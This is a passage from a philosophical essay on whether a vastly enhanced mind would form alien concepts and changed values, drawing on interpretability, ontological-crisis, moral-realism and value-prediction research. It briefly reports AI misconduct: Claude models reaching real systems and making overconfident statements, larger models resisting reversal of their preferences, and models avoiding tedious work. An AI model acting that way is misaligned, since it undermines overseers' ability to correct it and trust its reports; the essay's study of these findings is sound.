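Some evidence seems to point the other way. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, and they describe these layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But the lower accuracy doesn't show that the deeper layers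 contain alien concepts. Those layers are closer to the choice of a move, so the network may have discarded information it no longer needed, or stored it in a form that the detectors couldn't read.

The short essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that unfamiliar concepts are more likely in theoretical subjects than in everyday categories. A better system for recognising dogs will probably still rely on the features that people use, because there may be no better way to tell what is a dog. But people keep replacing their theoretical concepts. We have concepts in fundamental physics that the ancient Greeks lacked, but hardly any new ones for dogs. By this reasoning, the immunologist's idea of a swollen joint is fairly safe from replacement, and her idea of an immune system is less so. However, the essay's comparison with a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500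 concerns unconceived ideas, since a child born in 500 and brought up today could become an electrical engineer.

### Finding something without knowing what it means

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, deal with far more than chess. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask in *Xeno-Interpretability* whether such a model might use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for, and how anyone would find out. They call these distinctions xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign".

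Their proposal depends on distinguishing between identifying a representation and interpreting it, which usually go together. Identifying a representation means being able to locate it in the network, tell when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it. Interpreting it means saying what it means. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models that is connected with refusing requests. When they remove it, the models refuse much less, and when they add it, the models refuse more. In this case, the researchers know both where the representation is and what it means. With a xeno-representation, they would be able to find it and use it to change the model's behaviour without knowing what it means.

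Pierucci and colleagues offer a good explanation for why nobody has reported such a thing. Most methods start with a human category, such as refusal, deception or grammatical number, and search the network for it. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers tend to judge its results by whether they can label them. The fact that everything found so far looks familiar is therefore weak evidence that networks contain only familiar concepts.

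The term "xeno-representation" covers both unconceived and ungraspable concepts. Pierucci and colleagues hope that research will make some of them understandable, which would show that those were only unconceived. Finding an unconceived concept would be interesting but not very surprising, since scientists regularly find things they have no concept for. Only an ungraspable concept would be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

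### What a thermometer could distinguish

To show that there is room for such representations, Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument like the one that leaves most endless decimals without a name:

1. All the descriptions that people could ever write down fit into a single endless list.
2. Treat a network as having infinitely many possible internal states. Any set of those states defines a possible distinction, between the states in the set and the states outside it.
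3. By a theorem of Cantor's, there are more of these sets than any list can hold.
4. So some possible distinctions have no finite description.

This is a cardinality argument, meaning that it relies on the sizes of sets. It is valid, but it doesn't depend on the network being intelligent, or even on its being a network. It applies equally to an ideal thermometer whose mercury can stand at any height between two marks. The thermometer has infinitely many states, and the sets of those states outnumber all possible descriptions. There are therefore distinctions among its states that no one could ever express, but nobody would conclude that the thermometer has thoughts beyond human reach.

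The argument counts the distinctions that somebody could draw among a system's states, but only the ones the system uses matter. A digital thermometer that reads from 0.0 to 99.9 has a thousand states and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of them, a number with 302 digits. If it beeps when a patient's temperature goes above 38, it uses one of those sets, the readings above 38.

Pierucci and colleagues accept most of this. They say that an arbitrary division of a network's states is not a representation, and that whether trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question. They also accept that a real network has a finite number of states, because it stores numbers to limited precision. Every distinction among its states therefore has a description in principle, even if that description is only a list too long to be useful.

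The argument also seems irrelevant, because any distinction that a network running on a computer uses has a finite description. The file containing the network and the program that runs it together specify how to draw the distinction, and both are finite. Cantor's theorem supplies distinctions with no finite description, so no such network could use them. An alien concept would have to be describable and still impossible to understand. That is possible, as the unreadably long arguments in the previous section suggest, but counting sets doesn't make it more likely.

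### How a search would go

The experimental part of the paper is more useful. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for an internal structure that appears reliably across many inputs and that changes the model's behavior when altered. Attempts to interpret it should also give vague or shifting answers, even though the structure stays the same.

The second property needs the most care, because damaging almost any part of a network will change its output somehow. The paper therefore recommends altering random directions by the same amount for comparison, and confirming an effect on fresh data, since anyone who searches through enough structures will find a striking effect by luck. Researchers could also measure which other representations lie close to the candidate and whether some operation reliably turns one into another. The effect of altering a structure needn't be meaningful. For example,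 it might make the first and fifteenth words of a reply more likely to both contain the letter "a", which would be an odd thing for a model to represent but is easy for anyone to understand.

Other examples are harder to put into words. A single internal feature might respond to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes how a law applies, and a picture in which the main object turns out to be background. People would say that all of these involve an upset expectation, but the model might be representing something more exact. Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a network that represents each as a list of numbers, the midpoint is their average, though they point out that it means nothing unless the model uses it. All these examples, including a catalogue of possible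 structures with names such as "echoid" and "xeno fold", are hypothetical. The paper proposes a search for such concepts and reports no confirmed case.

The last of the three properties is the weakest, because several people or programs may fail to agree on a label for a structure only because nobody has found the right words yet. The grandmasters could not have labelled AlphaZero's concept, but they got better at using it. For a stricter test, researchers could collect inputs that strongly activate the candidate, let people study some of them, and see whether those people could then pick out new ones. If they could, the concept wouldn't be alien, even if it had no name. If they kept failing after long and varied teaching, while other networks learned it quickly, that would be the best evidence so far for a concept that people can't learn.

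This also makes it harder to separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Suppose a researcher knows what activates a structure, what lies near it and what happens when she suppresses it, and can predict all this correctly for inputs she has never seen. It seems fair to say that she has the concept, because she is in much the same position as the physicist with Schrödinger's equation. Pierucci and colleagues, however, would say that she might still not know what the structure means.

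### Turning a network's activity into words

Some recent tools try to translate what happens inside a language model into ordinary sentences. Pierucci and colleagues explain that a natural language autoencoder writes a description of a model's internal activity, then tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserved. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies activity that makes particular words more likely later in the text, and so picks out the internal activity that the model can report.

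A measure of what gets lost in translation can mislead in both directions. A poor reconstruction wouldn't prove that anything was alien, since a paragraph about a crowded beach leaves out nearly everything in a photograph of it, although every object on the beach has a name. And a good reconstruction wouldn't prove that a person could follow the description, because the network that writes it and the network that reads it might be using ordinary words as a private code. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which something similar happened. Programs that had learned human language were then rewarded only for completing a task together, and their messages drifted away from ordinary usage but remained useful to the programs.

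Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable way to learn them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models had reached real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Anthropic found weak evidence that some of the models' statements were more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it. They add that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation, since a false or overconfident statement can be about familiar things.

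### Networks that agree with one another

A superior mind's concepts might be recognisable because it would be describing the same world as everyone else, and perhaps the world can be described well in only one way. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for neural networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text.

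Pierucci and colleagues report that a later analysis has weakened the evidence. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size, they found much less sign that whole representations were converging, but networks still matched in which items they placed close together. Two networks might both put spaniels next to terriers and canoes next to kayaks, but arrange dogs as a group differently in relation to boats. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

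Even the modest agreement has more than one possible cause. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and image models largely from pictures that people chose to take, so the models may agree because they discovered the same truths or because they reflect the same human choices. AlphaZero is better evidence because it arrived at many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. However, the rules of chess define what counts as a piece, a move and a win, while scientists have to develop many of the comparable concepts themselves.

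Convergence among machines would not make their concepts readable by people either. Bees and many birds can both see ultraviolet markings on petals that look plain yellow to us, and for most of history no human knew the markings were there. Pierucci and colleagues argue that two networks could likewise learn the same distinction independently, even though people have no description for it. They also mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are the most likely to match activity in human brains. If that is right, the best place to look for alien concepts is among the features peculiar to a single network. But the hypothesis concerns existing networks, and if a more accurate picture of the world needs stranger concepts, future networks could become more like one another and less like us.

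Agreement would still be useful to people who couldn't follow the details. Suppose a second immunologist expanded her intelligence by a different method, and both immunologists independently began to divide the body's defences along the same unfamiliar lines. Their colleagues would have good reason to think the division was real and worth learning. But they would need someone to teach it to them, and they wouldn't know in advance whether they could learn it.

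## How values change when the concepts behind them change

The immunologist wants to stop her patients' immune systems from attacking their joints. If her expanded self no longer divides the body into an immune system and everything else, that wish will refer to something missing from its picture of the world. Her expanded self may find an obvious replacement for the missing concept, several replacements that conflict, or none.

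### Four ways expansion could change her values

New facts change what a person wants as a means to something else. If the immunologist learns that a drug damages the kidneys, she will stop wanting to prescribe it, though she wants healthy patients as much as before. A new concept can give her something else to value. A doctor who lacks the concept of informed consent may care whether her patients recover but never think to care whether they understood and agreed to the operation.

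New experiences can change what a person wants in ways that reading about them may not. A man who has read widely about babies can still find that holding his daughter changes how he wants to spend his evenings. A change to the brain can also alter a motive directly. Some weight-loss drugs, for example, make people less interested in food without teaching them anything.

Greater intelligence would by itself give a person new concepts and any facts that follow from what she already knows. Somebody would still have to measure a patient's temperature for her to know whether he has a fever. Greater intelligence also wouldn't give her the experience of having a daughter, although faster thinking would bring some new experiences. If a colleague's one-second pause felt like days, she might well come to value conversation less.

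Philosophers disagree about whether greater intelligence alone would change a person's motives. The drug or surgery that expanded her mind might change them as a side effect, but then the cause would be the treatment rather than her greater intelligence. If a mind can discover by reasoning that one of its aims isn't worth having, as Müller and Cannon suppose, greater intelligence could also change her motives.

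### A corridor with an extra cell

A mind faces an ontological crisis when new concepts replace the ones in which it stated its goal, so that its values refer to things its new picture of the world no longer contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its builders defined by the movement of atoms. If they then give it quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new picture at all. The machine can't plan until it has a translation of its goal into the new terms.

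The builders could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the machine's own inputs, such as its thermometer reading, because those stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reading is only a stand-in for what people want. A machine whose only goal was a higher reading could hold a match to the thermometer.

In his much simpler worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so it gives that cell a value of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

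De Blanc's method translates each new cell back into the old picture, using probabilities where no single old cell is a clear match. The value of a new cell is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

new value = Σ (probability of matching an old cell) × (value of that old cell)

To find the probabilities, his program searched for translations in both directions that would let either picture be used in place of the other. If the agent translates its position into the old picture, takes a step there and translates back, it should end up where the new picture predicts. Both pictures should also predict that the agent will see the same things. The program began with random guesses and kept the changes that improved the fit. The first two columns below show the mapping from the best of ten runs, and the other columns apply it to two goals.

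| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, at nearly even odds | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. De Blanc considers this the natural answer, though he allows that the agent might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same cell in the old corridor but are different cells in the new one. What the agent sees supports choosing the end, since the end looks different from the cell beside it in both models of the corridor.

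Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell, a goal that de Blanc doesn't discuss. In the old corridor, that cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the second cell is one step from the left end, but the third is two steps from the right end. The mapping assigns the new second cell full value and the new third cell about half, because the new third cell resembles the old second and third cells about equally.

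That half credit would affect what the agent does. It would now value the middle cell about as much as a coin toss between the second cell, which it wants, and the fourth, which it doesn't. It had no such preference before, and its old goal gives no reason for one.

De Blanc notes that translating from one picture to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is roughly true for most cells, but the new middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. The old picture had no matching cell, much as a five-year-old's idea of heaviness doesn't include density.

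The immunologist has goals of both kinds. She wants her patients to climb the stairs without pain. Any accurate account of the body will still have to include that pain, so this goal is like the right end of the corridor. She also wants to calm overactive immune systems without weakening healthy ones. If her expanded self discovers a process that is partly defence and partly repair, she may not be able to tell from her old goal whether to calm it.

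De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and large models would need too much computing. It also requires both pictures, so the immunologist can't use anything like it tonight. He suggests that programmers could translate a machine's goal in advance into every picture it might adopt, but they couldn't list the pictures that depend on concepts they don't have.

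### When the thing valued turns out not to exist

Every cell of the new corridor had at least a rough counterpart in the old one. But suppose a family leaves rice on a shelf because they believe their grandfather's ghost wants it, and then they learn that there are no ghosts. They used to value a contented ghost above an angry one, and neither exists in their new picture of the world. If they cared only about the ghost's contentment, they have no reason left either to keep leaving rice or to stop. They may find that they also wanted to remember him, in which case they can keep leaving it. But that would be a separate value they already had, and a family next door who had only feared the ghost might throw the shelf away.

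In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) asks how people get through such changes. He imagines a robot that collects loose coins around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday objects, such as coins and furniture, until a prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot's goal requires a list of coins, but the new model contains only particles, so the robot crashes.

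People have had particle physics for about a century, yet they still care about everyday things such as coins. Wei Dai argues that they never really replaced their everyday picture of the world, which contains oneself, other people and lifeless matter, and in which pain is simply something a person has. They keep that picture and the values that depend on it, and add rules for consulting physics in a few situations. An engineer may use quantum mechanics all day to design a chip and never wonder which movements of particles make up his daughter's toothache.

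Wei Dai thinks this is clever but unlikely to work in a future where minds can merge or be copied in enormous numbers. One of his readers mentioned people who want to give everyone's views equal weight. "One person, one vote" is clear enough today, but it would give little guidance if a voter could make a thousand copies of herself before an election.

*Ontological Crisis*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a religious believer's loss of faith as a clear human example. Wei Dai thinks this is a mild crisis at most, since the believer's world still contains people and matter and differs only in having no gods. A reader replied that the change would be huge for anyone who ranked God's wishes above everything else, because only the considerations they had always ignored would be left. Wei Dai doubted that anyone's values are ordered that way, since religious people often break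 what they believe are God's commands.

Another reader distinguished, more usefully, between things that aren't fundamental and things that aren't real. Joints don't appear in the equations of particle physics, but they are made of things that do, so a value that refers to joints can survive. Ghosts aren't made of anything, so a value that refers to them has nothing to apply to. The immunologist should therefore worry more about concepts that her expanded self will discard than about those it will explain in finer detail.

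Wei Dai also takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate human values. Evolution put people's picture of the world together piecemeal, and if every way of carrying their values into a better picture is arbitrary, he thinks some people would have good reason to despair. One reader described being depressed for two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning, then finding that he still cared about things. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some of a person's motives don't depend on having a justification.

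### Whether smarter minds would come to agree

Where translation leaves a choice open, as it does for the agent that wanted the second cell, greater intelligence might still lead every mind to the same choice. Many moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, expect something like this. People who have never met agree about which numbers are prime, and on this view thinkers who were clear enough would agree about cruelty for a similar reason. Derek Parfit, who described the man indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, hoped that people who knew all the relevant facts and were free of distorting influences would reach similar moral beliefs.

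For this argument to work, moral truths must exist, intelligence must help a mind find them, and finding them must change what the mind wants. A swindler can know that he is doing wrong and still do it. So two expanded minds might agree about every moral question and still behave differently, unless knowing that something is wrong brings some motive to avoid it.

Opponents of realism about values hold that the values a mind ends up with depend on the ones it starts with. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but that reason alone can't give them something to want. Charles Darwin remarked that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street developed this into an argument against realism. She argued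 that natural selection favoured whatever values helped our ancestors leave descendants, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched truths that are independent of us. On her view, what is valuable for someone follows from the values she already has. A person and a reasoning bee could then both reflect perfectly and reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken.

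Realists can reply that evolution also produced the brain that does arithmetic, and nobody doubts arithmetic for that reason. But the two cases seem different. Correct counting helped our ancestors because it was correct. Someone who saw three lions enter the bushes and two come out was safer knowing that one was still there. Caring for your children helps you leave descendants whether or not there is an independent truth that you ought to care for them. Realists therefore have to explain how people came to detect moral truths. This doesn't prove that there are none, and a much more intelligent mind might find a way to detect them that evolution didn't supply.

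A third view attributes changes in values to the process of inquiry. Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that any AI able to do pioneering science must be willing to rethink its basic picture of the world, and so must be open to changing its values. He concludes that a machine fixed on making paperclips would probably never get far enough to be unstoppable. The corridor is a small counterexample, because the agent revises its picture of the world but keeps its goal. Gillis's argument is stronger for goals like the second cell, where every revision leaves the agent something to decide, but even then it might decide quickly and carry on.

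Neither agreement nor persistent disagreement among expanded minds would settle the dispute. They might agree because they all started as humans with much the same upbringing, and if they kept disagreeing, a realist could say that some of them had further to go. Both sides can accept that the immunologist will drop any value that rests on a factual mistake. Beyond that, the prediction that minds will agree in their moral beliefs looks easier to defend than the prediction that they will want the same things. This comparison is a somewhat weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis.

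### How well people foresee changes in their values

No one has observed a person's intelligence grow a thousandfold, but psychologists have tested how well people predict changes in their values over a decade. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. A randomly chosen group then answered as they expected to in ten years, and the rest answered as they would have ten years earlier. People generally predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the same years of life. The gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50.

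In another study, 170 people were asked how much they would pay for a concert. Those asked what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years offered $129 on average. Those asked what they would pay to see a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago offered $80.

Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people find future changes hard to imagine and wrongly conclude that such changes are unlikely. If they are right, the immunologist is especially likely to make this mistake, because she can't imagine a value that depends on a concept she lacks.

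The study of values compared predictions with memories, not with measured change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, considered this its main weakness. Quoidbach and colleagues had made one check against measured change, using a survey that gave 3,808 adults the same personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the change between the two tests scored 0.52, remembered change 0.51, and predicted change 0.65. So people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, though the check covered personality, not values.

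The form of the question causes another problem. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7. Her best single guess is still 5, so the researchers would record a prediction of no change, even though she expects to move by two points. Quoidbach and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The researchers found the same pattern, but again they could compare predictions only with people's memories of how much they had changed.

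In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) tested the values and personality of 155 students twice, a year apart, and of 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, the students predicted less change than the tests later recorded, by 0.72 standard deviations. Their largest errors were about decline. Few expected their ratings to fall overall, but in most of the tests about half the ratings did.

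Part of that gap may be measurement error. A student who ticks 6 in one test and 7 in the next counts as having changed, even if he hasn't. His prediction contains less of this error because he made it in the same sitting as his first rating. A ten-item personality test was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern, and it was more reliable than the five-item test that did.

The most direct challenge concerned life satisfaction. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of a survey of 2,390 American adults and found that 37.7% had predicted the right amount of change, 26.4% too much and 35.9% too little. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed data from the same survey person by person and found that people underestimated change on average. Quoidbach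 and his colleagues argued that a population's average satisfaction can stay almost constant while each person's changes. The average underestimate was small, however, at 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and life satisfaction isn't a value.

The mistake may be largest for what people regard as their character. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, and personality was rated among the least changeable. In surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries, it changed about as much as income, health and self-esteem, and often more. The immunologist should expect more change than feels natural to her. How much more is unknown, because none of these people became vastly more intelligent between tests.

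### Preferences in more capable machines

Language models can be compared across levels of ability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They tested whether each model's preferences were consistent by looking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%.

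When choices fit together, a utility function can summarise them by giving each outcome a number. The models' answers varied between attempts, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. If the means are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the probability is about 0.92. Utilities fitted in this way predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

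Coherent preferences aren't necessarily admirable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which is weak evidence that more capable minds might resist further changes to their values.

Larger models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models had learned from much the same text, though a moral realist might hope that they were approaching the moral truth. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training, so comparing them is only a rough substitute for following one mind as it grows.

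Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. A model that really prefers one outcome to another should still prefer the first after it improves. They used 100 ladders of seven statements, each rung better than the one below, and compared every rung with 30 statements from outside the ladder. On average, the models' choices had no reversals in only 59.5% of cases. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. With reasoning off, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning on, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

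This test may overstate some models' coherence and understate others'. A model fails if its rate of choosing the rungs dips even slightly, but passes if it rejects all seven every time, because its rate never falls. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, had an unusually flat average curve.

A coherent set of choices may have little to do with motivation. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of new choices by seven models. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could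 do better when told to. This is good evidence that the preferences didn't act as incentives in these tasks. The preferences may still be real, since a conscientious surgeon can like some patients more than others and operate equally well on all of them.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices consequences by having 20 models start on the tasks they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A), with a correlation of −0.67. The evidence was weaker for tasks taken from people's jobs. Without the models that strongly favoured an option because of its position, the correlation was −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance.

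They also found a preference that developers had no obvious reason to want. Models tended to choose the short version of a job over the long one more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was generally larger in more capable models. If the immunologist's expanded self came to avoid routine work in the same way, it might stop seeing patients without ever deciding that they mattered less.

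## Whether the present self can judge its wiser successor's values

Suppose the immunologist learned that her expanded self would give up seeing patients and be glad she had. Philosophers have defended two reactions to such news. She might take it as a warning that she was about to lose something she loves, or as expert advice, since it would come from someone far cleverer who remembered her whole career.

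### One bite and no way back

The case for distrust usually starts from the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), in which you have a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. You would be immortal, strong and fast, with new senses, and you would look wonderful in any clothes. You would also have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though modern vampires get theirs from cows and chickens. All your friends have done it. They say they would never go back, and that they can't explain why to a mere human.

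Paul argues that you can't rationally choose whether to become a vampire by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you can't know what a vampire's life is like until you are one. Your vampire friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

The bite is epistemically transformative because it gives you knowledge that you could get in no other way. It is also personally transformative because it changes what you care about, and perhaps what kind of person you are. An experience can be one without the other. Trying durian for the first time teaches you the taste of a new fruit but leaves your life as it was. A man who goes bankrupt for the second time already knows what it is like, but he may come out of it caring much less about money. Paul is most interested in experiences that are transformative in both ways, such as having a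 first child.

The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A visitor at breakfast in Thailand who has eaten pineapple but never durian can't value the taste of durian, so she can't use the rule to choose by taste. She could use other people's ratings instead. Suppose half of first-time eaters rate durian at +10 and half at −10, and she rates pineapple at 4. Durian then has an expected utility of 0, so she should choose the pineapple. Paul accepts that people can decide on impersonal facts like these, but finds this unsatisfying for the largest decisions about one's own life. The immunologist can't use this method at all, because nobody has yet had an intelligence a thousand times greater and rated the experience.

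Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) adds a problem that more information wouldn't solve. A woman loves her life without children and has no wish to change it. All the research says that if she had a child she would come to think parenthood far better. Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain:

| | Life without children | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| By her values now | 8 | 3 |
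| By her values as a parent | 2 | 9 |

Under the rule, she should stay childless if she uses the top row and have a child if she uses the bottom row. She could know all four numbers exactly and still not know which row to use. If she aims for the highest number, she has to override what she cares about now in favour of someone she doesn't want to become, which Paul describes as a kind of self-alienation.

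### Three premises and a narrow conclusion

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, turn Paul's idea into an argument about enhancement:

1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she considers enough substantial information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Human enhancements can be transformative experiences, or lead to them.
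4. So in some cases it may be impossible, even in principle, to choose an enhancement rationally.

Lyreskog and McKeown write "in some cases" because they don't think that most enhancements are transformative. They also don't want to ban the ones that are, since becoming a parent is transformative too and people are free to do it.

To illustrate the first premise, they imagine a game show contestant who wants as much money as possible and can take either of two boxes, one of which holds much more than the other. One box is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise. The other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. Nothing she knows indicates which box holds more. She knows enough to decide to take a box, but not enough to work out which is better. She therefore wouldn't be making a mistake if she took the purple one, but she would be foolish to walk away from both.

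The immunologist may be in the same position. She doesn't know what expanded thought feels like, but she may have good grounds for expecting it to help her cure people. Lyreskog and McKeown aim their argument at cases where someone must know what an enhancement feels like to understand what it is good for. If she wants the expansion for her patients' sake, she doesn't need that knowledge, just as a surgeon doesn't need to know what an anaesthetic feels like.

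They also say, in a footnote, that a person can rationally choose to stay as she is because she knows what her present life is like. They admit that someone might argue the opposite, and the opposite seems right if she only wants the better of two experiences, because she can't rank one above the other if she can't put a value on both. Staying the same may still be sensible for a different reason, which is that she can usually change her mind later.

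The second premise depends on how much a person can learn about an experience without having it. Paul argues that you can know what an experience is like only if you have had it, and that you can roughly judge its value to you only if you know what it is like. Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, replies that both steps are plausible only if "know what it is like" means something different in each.

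Cath grades knowledge of what an experience is like as gold, silver or bronze. A soldier who has been to war has gold knowledge of what it is like. Someone who has only read soldiers' memoirs has bronze. An ambulance officer who reads the same memoirs can have silver, because she has treated people in shock with terrible injuries and can recognise what the soldiers describe. Only gold knowledge requires having had the experience. But it is far from obvious that anyone needs gold knowledge to judge roughly what an experience would be worth to her.

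Cath's main argument for this starts from memory. A woman who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye decides whether to go again by imagining it. Her mental picture is much poorer than the real island, but Paul accepts that it is good enough to choose by. Cath sees no reason why an equally imperfect picture, built from similar experiences and other people's accounts, couldn't be good enough too. For example, a woman who panics in small spaces can work out that she would hate caving without trying it.

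He concedes that this fails for an entirely new sense. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who has one chance at an operation that would let him see. Nothing he has heard or touched is enough like sight for him to work out what a sunset would be worth to him.

An expansion would probably involve both sorts of change. The immunologist already knows how it feels when everything makes sense one morning after a slow week, and how a new concept can reorganise a subject. That gives her something like silver knowledge of being faster and better informed. If expansion also gave her a new way of forming concepts, which McGinn thought any mind would need in order to understand consciousness, she might be as badly placed as the saxophonist. She can therefore judge the first months of her expansion much better than the last ones.

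Evidence for the third premise is thin. In *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, Tubig and Klein describe interviews with people who have a close relative with dementia and may be at risk of it themselves. The interviewees watched short videos about imaginary brain implants, including one that would let its user remember a long shopping list. Some found it hard to picture themselves with such an implant. One liked the idea of getting back the mind they had at 20, but said of going beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like."

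Tubig and Klein suggest that enhancement may be transformative, so that no description could have helped people imagine it. They also consider whether the videos simply told people too little. This second explanation looks better for the memory implant, because interviewees asked practical questions, such as whether the memories would still be there the next day, and an answer would have made the implant easier to imagine. There is no evidence either way for extreme enhancement. Lyreskog and McKeown remark that no human has ever had an IQ of 500, which puts people today in the same position as people before the first astronauts.

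Paul proposes asking whether you want to discover who you will become, rather than what the new life would be like. Lyreskog and McKeown agree that this could make the choice rational for someone who values discovery highly enough, though they say that advocates of enhancement hardly ever give it as a reason. It should appeal to a scientist such as the immunologist, but it applies equally to every large change. She could also discover who she would become by joining a convent or the army. To choose among these changes, or to weigh her curiosity against her patients, she needs some idea of how each would turn out. Discoveries can also go badly. Lyreskog and McKeown mention Buzz Aldrin, who had a profound experience on the moon, came home to find "no project worth pouring myself into", and struggled with alcoholism for years.

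### Better, but perhaps not for her

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that people who fully understood radical enhancement would turn it down. He defines it as improving important abilities "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Blackford, 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). He approves of smaller improvements and considers enhancement generally good, but thinks a person can have too much of it.

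His argument relies on what he calls species relativism. Some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but may have no value for members of another, so a human being should judge an enhancement by human standards. The enhanced person may well say that she is delighted, but Agar expects this whether or not she chose well, because the enhancement has changed the standards she uses. According to Lyreskog and McKeown, he also thinks that experiences mean less to us the further they lie outside the normal range, and so are worth less to us than the ones they replace. Suppose the immunologist has played chess with her brother every Sunday for thirty years. After the expansion, she could beat him without paying attention. She might also have much greater pleasures, but Agar would still ask whether the woman who enjoyed those Sundays had gained anything.

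Blackford replies that Agar can't appeal to human values as a single set, since people disagree so much about what matters. Even a shared set might include a wish to escape human limits. Some of Agar's worries are also guesses. For example, he predicts that people who stopped ageing would fear accidents so much that they would hardly dare to do anything. That could happen, but Blackford sees little reason to expect it of everyone.

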